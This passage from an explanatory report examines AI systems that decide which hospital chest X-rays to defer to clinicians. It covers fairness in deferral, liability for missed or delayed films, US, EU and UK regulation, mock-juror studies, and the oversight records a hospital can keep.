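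In one of the datasets, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so models can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. They then fail on patients who have fluid but no tube, many of whom are still undiagnosed. Because this group is clinical rather than demographic, a hospital would not find it by breaking down results by age and sex. The gaps between groups shrank considerably when the researchers trained models to be about equally accurate in every group before any deferral, but that requires group labels in the training data.

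A model that is less confident about some patient groups will also defer their cases more often. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unequal Uncertainty* that withholding uncertain predictions leaves under-represented groups waiting more often for an unaided human decision. Their legal analysis covers credit and reoffending in the UK, but the concern also applies to hospitals with long queues. In the Indian eye service, photographs were ungradable for 32.5% of patients over 60 and 14.9% of younger ones. The service refers patients with ungradable photographs to a specialist, so older people make more unnecessary trips.

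### Deferral to clinicians who are biased

Madras and colleagues recognised in their original work on learning to defer that passing on a case can be unfair if the person who receives it is biased. They added a penalty to the training loss for differences between two groups, $A$ and $B$, in the error rates of the whole system:

$$\text{loss} + \alpha \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|FPR_A - FPR_B| + |FNR_A - FNR_B|\big).$$

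$FPR$ and $FNR$ are the false positive and false negative rates, and $\alpha$ sets how much accuracy the system may give up for equality. Tests of the method used health insurance records and data about criminal defendants, with simulated decision-makers. In one test, the decision-maker was unreliable for men, with 30% of the decisions about them reversed at random. The system learned to defer fewer men's cases and more women's cases to the decision-maker. The systems with the highest overall accuracy also tended to have the highest accuracy for their worst-served group.

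The method requires knowing which group a patient belongs to. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (Zhang, Masroor and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that needs group labels only for training. It has a separate classifier for each group and a routing network that uses only the image to choose among the classifiers and the clinician. The paper reports better trade-offs between accuracy, equality and clinicians' workload than with methods that address fairness or deferral separately.

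Neither approach helps if the training data contain the same bias as the clinicians. If clinicians miss more heart disease in women and their diagnoses are used as the correct answers, the AI's correct alarms for the women they missed will count as errors. The deferral rule will then learn to defer most to clinicians on the cases they get wrong. Avoiding this requires independent evidence of the correct diagnosis, such as a blood test or a later diagnosis, for patients in every group.

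### A one-sided reading list

Deferral can also change how well people judge the cases they receive. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) first tested which cases three deferral methods pass on. In a set of chest X-rays, about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred about 10% of all test images, they deferred 38% to 48% of those showing a collapsed lung. Training on artificially unbalanced versions of three other datasets had a similar effect, and the rarer a class was in training, the larger its share of the deferred cases.

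The researchers then asked 226 people recruited online to sort 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. One group got an even mix of the two classes, and in the other two groups 90% of the images belonged to one class. No participant learned whether their answers were right.

| Mix of images | Accuracy on smooth galaxies | Accuracy on the others |
|---|---|---|
| Half and half | 72% | about 78% |
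| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% |
| 10% smooth | 79% | about 65% |

The two approximate figures follow from the overall accuracies. In both unbalanced groups, people did worse on whichever class was more common, probably because they expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after a long run of identical answers. When they switched answers, they were wrong more often after a longer run. The mix affected which class people got wrong but had no significant effect on overall accuracy.

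The opposite usually happens when people search for something rare. Pesenti and colleagues cite studies in which airport screeners and mammogram readers missed more targets when targets were uncommon, which fits the Norwegian screening results described earlier. Radiologists know that most films are normal, so they have less reason to expect an even mix. The galaxy study also concerned types of image rather than groups of patients. Telling people that deferred cases may be unevenly distributed, as the study suggests, would take almost no effort, but the study didn't test it.

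### Auditing each group

The 3/n rule applies to each patient group separately. If a group makes up 5% of the closed cases, 3,000 clean audits include about 150 of its members. The upper limit on that group's miss rate is then 2%, twenty times the overall limit. A hospital can audit small groups more heavily, as long as it weights each group by its true share of closed cases when it calculates the overall rate. Showing a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 in each of five groups would still take 15,000 clean audits.

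Some groups have too few patients to audit. Of the 1,230 skin lesions in the study by Earnshaw and colleagues, four belonged to patients recorded as African. Even if the software had judged all four correctly, the upper limit for its error rate in that group would be 53%.

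## Who answers for a routed case: oversight and liability in hospitals

An audit or a return visit may reveal that the AI wrongly cleared a sick patient's X-ray. As the law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* notes, AI has no legal personality in England and Wales, so a patient who wants compensation for the error has to claim against a person or an organisation.

### A collapsed lung on a film the AI kept

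Suppose the 3 a.m. film arrives on the busy night described earlier. The AI calls it normal, with an 8% chance of a miss. The hospital tested the system with a limit of 5%, but the limit rises with the backlog and is now 9%, so the film isn't sent to a clinician. The patient goes home with a collapsed lung and returns the next day much sicker.

The developer answers for the product. A patient might argue that the software reported an 8% chance of a miss when the true figure was 20%, or that it let hospitals raise the limit without warning them that nobody had tested it above 5%. If the 8% was accurate and the instructions were clear, it is hard to call a miss a defect, because the developer never promised that the software would miss nothing. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, which most US states follow, the maker of a prescription device meets its duty to warn patients by warning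 their doctor, but this defence is hard to apply when no doctor sees the case.

The hospital is probably the most exposed to liability, because it decided in advance that the AI could keep every such film with a risk of up to 9%. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a hospital owes its patients a direct duty to adopt and enforce adequate rules and policies, and a limit on AI risk looks like such a policy. The hospital's best defence is that sending the film to a clinician would have harmed other patients more by making them wait, but it needs to have made that calculation before the miss and kept a record of it.

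The doctor on duty has a good defence if she never saw the film, received no alert and had no reason to look for it. Her position is weaker if she knew the patient was breathless and discharged him only because the report was normal.

Whoever set the roster created part of the backlog that raised the limit. That person usually works for the hospital, which would normally pay any compensation, but the roster's role still matters for preventing another miss. Lowering the limit won't help much if one doctor still has to cover a list meant for two.

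The patient also has to show that the decision made a difference. English courts generally ask whether proper care would more likely than not have prevented the harm. Of 100 films like this one, eight show disease. A rested doctor would have found five of the eight, so the odds favour the patient. If the doctor was tired and would have found only one, a claim about the threshold would probably fail. The patient would then do better to argue that the hospital should not have left such a tired doctor in charge of the films.

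### A deferred film that waited too long

Now suppose the AI defers the same film and nobody misreads it, but the doctor opens it more than two hours later, too late to prevent serious harm.

A hospital can sometimes predict such a delay from the number of films it sends to one reader each hour. In the earlier queueing example, about 13.5% of films take more than two hours when the system defers 9 an hour, compared with about 0.03% when it defers 6.

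Courts have held hospitals responsible for delays in summoning doctors. In *Bull v Devon Area Health Authority*, an English case about a birth in 1970, a mother waited about an hour for a senior doctor to deliver her second twin. The Court of Appeal found the authority liable without requiring the family to identify one careless doctor. It reasoned that either the system for summoning doctors was inadequate or staff had failed to operate it properly.

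The doctor on duty is more likely to be liable than in the first case because the film was on her list. She may have been negligent if the system notified her that the film was urgent and she read routine films first, but probably not if she was resuscitating someone else. The developer may be liable if the notification never arrived, or if the software had no way to draw attention to a film that remained unread.

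Responsibility is hardest to assign when two reasonable decisions together cause a problem. For example, a manager may set the roster for 6 deferrals an hour, and the radiology department may later make the deferral rule more cautious, raising the number to 9. The hospital should therefore require the same person or committee to approve both the deferral threshold and the staffing it depends on.

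The log can also create a problem if the system hides the AI's estimate from the doctor to avoid automation bias. Suppose the AI put the chance of a collapsed lung at 45%. The hospital's records would show that it had held a warning for two hours without telling the doctor. Moving the film up the list would have been a reasonable compromise, even though its position might have given the doctor a hint.

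### The rules in the United States

The FDA's 2026 guidance on decision support isn't binding, but it gives examples similar to routing. The table combines them with the classification rule for triage software.

| What the software does | Position |
|---|---|
| Scores a chest film, then closes or defers it | Device, because it analyses a medical image |
| Moves suspicious scans up the reading list | Device, in the triage category |
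| Uses a radiologist's written findings to decide whether a stroke patient should go to a major centre | Device, because the decision is time-critical |
| Detects possible sepsis from patient records and alerts staff | Device, for the same reason |
| Sorts patients with chronic low back pain into conservative care or referral to a surgeon, for a clinician to review | The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements |
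| Recommends care for acute back pain after an injury | Device |

The stroke example is the most useful for routing. The software counts as a device because it gives a specific and urgent instruction, even though a radiologist has already analysed the image and the software never does.

None of the guidance's examples is a deferral rule. An add-on like CoDoC, which uses a diagnostic model's score and no images, might pass the test that excludes image analysis, because the guidance treats a summary of the output from legally marketed detection software as ordinary medical information. It would probably fail a different test when it closed a case, because the exemption covers software that gives recommendations to a health professional, and no professional would receive one. For an add-on that only deferred cases, the exemption would be easier to argue during the day than at 3 a.m., when the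 decision is urgent.

The ban on removing cases from the reading queue applies only to triage devices. The regulation, in FindLaw's copy, defines that category and does not forbid all autonomous reading, so a developer could seek authorisation for a different kind of device, as the maker of IDx-DR did for eye screening. But a hospital that wrote its own rule for removing films from the queue based on a triage product's score would be using the product outside its category.

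Federal device rules give hospitals no checklist for monitoring software that marks suspicious areas on images. In an order published in the Federal Register (2020), the FDA moved this software into a less strictly regulated class. One commenter asked it to require data collection after sale, periodic retraining of clinicians and a quality assurance process. The FDA declined, partly because its existing controls covered makers' quality systems and user training, and partly because there are many approaches to quality assurance, but it said manufacturers should consider how to detect changes in performance over time.

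The FDA has since refused to exempt certain radiology AI products for detection, diagnosis and triage from premarket review. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that the agency rejected a petition for the exemption in a letter of 1 April 2026, citing variable performance, false results and the limits of monitoring after sale. RSNA had objected that the exemption would cover new products as well as small changes to existing ones.

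An August 2026 FDA discussion paper may eventually lead to rules that come closer to covering routing systems. The paper proposes setting requirements by a device's clinical significance and degree of autonomy, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A routing system would be hard to place on the autonomy scale, because it acts alone on some films and passes others to a doctor. The discussion paper covers only generative AI and sets no policy.

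Hospitals that receive federal funds also have duties under anti-discrimination law. A 2024 rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act gave them until May 2025 to start making reasonable efforts to identify decision support tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. This duty would apply to a deferral rule that sends all films of small children to a clinician, because it uses age. A deferral rule that uses only the image has no such input, but the general ban on discrimination still applies.

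Some states require clinicians to review AI output or tell patients that AI was used. Under a Texas law from 2025, SB 1188, practitioners who use AI for diagnosis must review the records it creates and tell their patients that they use it. The law does not mention autonomous reading, but its review requirement seems hard to reconcile with a film that no clinician reads. A second Texas law, in effect since January 2026, requires providers to disclose the use of AI in treatment, though in an emergency they may do so as soon as reasonably possible. California's AB 3030 requires a disclaimer on messages about a patient's health written by generative AI, unless a licensed professional has reviewed them. A routing system that decides whether a clinician reviews a message therefore also determines whether the message needs a disclaimer.

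None of these federal or state rules sets a maximum risk for the cases an AI keeps, a maximum wait for those it defers, or a minimum number of people to receive them. Utah's pilot for prescription renewals comes closest, because it limits which drugs the software may renew and requires initial checks by doctors.

### The rules in the European Union

EU device law already allows some autonomous reading, as the certificates for Vara and ChestLink show. Under the Medical Device Regulation, a certificate covers a stated purpose. If a hospital closes cases with software certified only to support a reader, it can no longer rely on the maker's tests for protection. Under Article 16, an organisation that changes a device's intended purpose can take on the manufacturer's legal obligations.

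Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article mentions deferral or requires a clinician to look at every case.

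For medical devices, these duties have not yet started. A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them, and Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates its entry into force to 27 July 2026. The European Parliament's summary and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* both give start dates of 2 August 2028 for AI covered by EU product safety law, which includes medical devices, and 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. The Act's list of stand-alone uses includes triage of emergency patients, so an emergency department's routing system might fall under the earlier date.

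The duties could also change before they take effect. The European Commission may limit AI Act requirements where laws on medical devices and other products already contain similar ones, according to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a separate December 2025 proposal to make device law the main framework for medical AI. A hospital signing a five-year contract in 2026 should still ask for the oversight features in Article 14, since it will probably need most of them under either framework.

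The revised Product Liability Directive affects the developer in the first example because it treats software as a product. An injured patient has to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused harm, but not that the developer was careless. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect that the patient has shown to be likely. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so software that a hospital installed in 2025 stays under the older rules unless a later update changes it substantially.

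This helps a patient whose film the AI scored wrongly because of a defect, but it does much less for a patient harmed by a 9% limit or a two-hour queue. A hospital's threshold and roster are part of its service, and each country's own law still governs claims about them.

### The position in the United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical software under general device law, which has no specific rule on deferral. In 2025 the agency set up an independent commission to advise on reform. The commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026, but they are not yet binding. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) says that the government and the agency will respond formally.

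One proposal that would suit routing well is to start new AI models under close supervision and tight limits, like learner drivers, and give them fuller authorisation after they have been shown to work safely in practice. For a chest X-ray system, this could mean that clinicians read every film at first and the AI closes the lowest-risk films only after a silent trial.

The commission also proposed that contracts between makers and healthcare providers state which risk controls each side will operate, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. It wants the health department to ensure that patients can obtain redress when their care falls below a reasonable standard. A contract for the 3 a.m. system could make the developer responsible for calibration and the hospital for the limit and the staff. This would settle much of the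 argument between them in advance, but the patient would not be bound by it and could still claim against either.

Ordinary negligence and contract law apply until Parliament or the courts decide otherwise. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that issues statements on how English law applies to new technology, published one on harm caused by AI. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports its conclusion that professionals may be liable for using AI negligently or for failing to use it when a competent colleague would have. Developers of general-purpose models will usually not be liable for harm they could not foresee. The statement isn't legally binding, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, but judges may find it persuasive.

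The final version covers non-delegable duties more fully than the draft, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). An organisation with such a duty remains responsible to the patient even if it gives the work to a contractor. If a court decided that reading the night film fell under such a duty, the hospital could not escape liability by showing that it had chosen a reputable AI supplier.

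### What professional bodies recommend

AMIA's proposals divide "human in the loop" into four loops. In the design loop, clinicians and patients help develop the tool. In the clinical loop, someone receives an output and accepts or overrides it. The governance loop covers who approves a tool and which trade-offs are acceptable, and the learning loop covers monitoring and updates.

No one in the clinical loop reviewed the film that the AI kept. Any human control came from the governance loop, where someone agreed that the limit could rise to 9%, and from the learning loop, where someone should have checked what happened to films between 5% and 9%. AMIA argues that even having a clinician check the output is not enough, because clinicians have limited information about how the algorithm works. It wants institutional bodies with authority over the use of AI, and consistent federal law instead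 of different rules in each state.

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, issued voluntary guidance with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. It recommends a formal governance structure, openness with patients, checks for bias, local monitoring and confidential reporting of safety events. These recommendations apply to both the model and the deferral rule, but they include no numbers for risk or staffing.

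In 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards placed more responsibility on individual physicians, holding them accountable for how they use AI and for harm that results. This is reasonable when a doctor decides to consult a tool, but it does not clearly apply to a doctor whose hospital installed a routing system that never showed her the film.

Radiologists' organisations have focused on AI products and how they are monitored. Stephen Harden, president of the Royal College of Radiologists, welcomed the UK commission's support for monitoring devices once they are in use, saying it would give doctors confidence in AI tools. The college says it helped develop the proposals (RCR, 2026).

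### How mock jurors judge a clinician who disagreed with the AI

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that an AI result can change how people judge a radiologist's mistake. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public judged two hypothetical lawsuits. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, the radiologist missed a chest abnormality, and the patient died after a delay in treatment. Four groups received different information about AI, and a fifth received none.

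Participants judged a radiologist who missed an abnormality more harshly when the AI had found it, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* Telling participants how often the AI was wrong reduced this effect. They were more lenient when the AI had missed the abnormality too.

A later experiment by some of the same researchers tested whether the order of reading matters. According to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, 282 participants judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged.

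| How the radiologist read the scan | Participants who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Once, after seeing the AI's result | 74.7% |
| Twice, before and after seeing the AI's result | 52.9% |
| Without AI | 56.3% |

Reading twice removed the apparent penalty for disagreeing with a correct AI. People may have seen the second reading as a sign of care. This explanation is more likely than AuntMinnie's, that the first radiologist seemed to rubber-stamp the AI, because that radiologist had rejected the AI's finding.

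A hospital should be cautious about redesigning its system around these results. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians scored higher on the final diagnosis and next steps if they saw the AI's analysis first. The order that looks better to a jury may therefore be worse for some patients. A second reading also takes time that a busy service lacks. Real juries also hear expert witnesses and discuss the case.

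The experiments also have a more basic bias, because they cover only disagreements in which the AI was right. Most real lawsuits over a missed finding would have the same bias, since a radiologist who correctly rejects a false alarm prevents harm and gives the patient no reason to sue. If clinicians learn mainly from these lawsuits, they will start to agree with the AI more often than its accuracy justifies.

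A radiologist had looked at the scan in every version of these cases, so the results provide little evidence about how jurors would judge a hospital that let the AI read a scan without a radiologist, or a doctor who made a mistake when the system had withheld a correct AI result from her. In the second situation, the log should clearly record that she never saw the result, because a jury may otherwise assume that she saw it and ignored it.

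### Naming a clinician who cannot check the cases

The simplest approach is to have a clinician sign every result, including those the AI would have closed. Critics argue that this may add a person to blame without adding a check. The UK commission warned that clinicians could become a "liability sink" when AI goes wrong, and the doctors' defence organisation Medical Protection agreed. Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* quotes Medical Protection's deputy medical director, Sarah Townley, as saying that responsibility should sit with whoever can best control the risk.

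The queue example shows that a signature can be weak evidence of a careful reading. Suppose 20 films arrive each hour and the system defers 9 to the radiologist, who spends 6 minutes on each. She has 6 minutes left for the other 11 films, or about 33 seconds each, with no break. With 6 deferrals an hour, she would have about 103 seconds for each of the remaining 14. She can't read the remaining films as carefully as the deferred ones in either case, but she signs them all. Automation bias weakens the check further, because she knows the AI has called all of these remaining films normal.

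There are still good reasons to want a named clinician. Patients told the UK commission that they want AI to support clinicians and want clear accountability if something goes wrong. Someone has to receive a complaint, explain the result and reopen the case. Committees are bad at this, and "shared responsibility" can mean that every party blames another. A professional who could lose a licence also has a strong personal reason to object to an unsafe limit.

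The two sides are partly talking about different jobs. A named clinician can usefully answer for the limit if she has the data to judge it and the power to lower it, but not for the content of a film she had 33 seconds to read. Hospitals could sensibly name a senior clinician for the routing system as a whole, hold the doctor on duty responsible only for films that reached her, and record the rest as read by AI alone.

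This arrangement can still go wrong if the senior clinician can't get more staff. She must then either let the AI keep riskier films or let patients wait, and she takes the blame either way. The roster therefore has to be part of what she approves, and hospital management should have to overrule her in writing if it wants to run the service with fewer people than she approved.

### What the hospital should decide and record

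The table marks each item as required by law, recommended by a public or professional body, or inferred from the two cases and the evidence in earlier sections. The EU entries refer to AI Act duties that apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028, unless the law changes again.

| Decision | What to record | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves thresholds | The person or committee, the evidence, and the roster the threshold assumes | Recommended by AMIA in general terms; joint approval with the roster is inferred |
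| The highest AI risk allowed | A ceiling that the backlog cannot raise, with the reasons for it | Inferred |
| Minimum staffing for deferred cases | Number of readers, expected deferrals per hour, longest acceptable wait, and whom to call | Inferred; the EU will require competent overseers with adequate support |
| Override rights | Who may reopen a closed film, reverse a result or take over a case | Recommended; the EU will require systems to allow it |
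| A log of each routing decision | See below | Inferred; the EU will require hospitals to keep automatic logs for at least six months |
| Risk of discrimination | Which rules use age, sex or other protected traits, and what the hospital did about the risk | Required in US hospitals with federal funding, under the 2024 rule |
| What patients are told | The wording, and when they receive it | Required in Texas; recommended by the Joint Commission and the UK commission |
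| When to switch the system off | The triggers, who decides, and who reads the films afterwards | Specific triggers are inferred; the EU will require suspension when the hospital has reason to think the system presents a risk |

For the 3 a.m. film, a useful log entry would include the model's version and score, the limit in force then and the reason for it, the number of cases waiting, and who was available. If the system deferred the film, the entry should also show when it notified someone, when that person opened the film, and whether she saw any AI output. Most of this is impossible to reconstruct later. If the log contained only the score and the final report, a reviewer could not tell that the limit had moved from 5% to 9%.

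Six months is also a short time to keep such records. A missed cancer may take years to appear, so a hospital should keep the log for as long as it keeps the image and the report.

Hospitals should tell patients whether AI helped a clinician or worked alone. If the hospital gives only a general notice that it uses AI, the breathless patient won't know that nobody has looked at his X-ray. The hospital could add a plain sentence to the report to tell him this and explain how to ask for a doctor to read it. None of the laws described here requires that exact sentence, but it would give the patient a chance to catch an error that no one else is likely to notice.

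The doctor on duty should be able to switch the system off without waiting for a manager. She might do this if the AI has called several obviously abnormal films normal, or if the input checks have stopped working. But all 20 films an hour would then come to her, and one reader can read only 10 in that time. After three hours, about 30 would be waiting. Switching the system off is therefore of little use unless the hospital has also arranged for someone to help her read the films.
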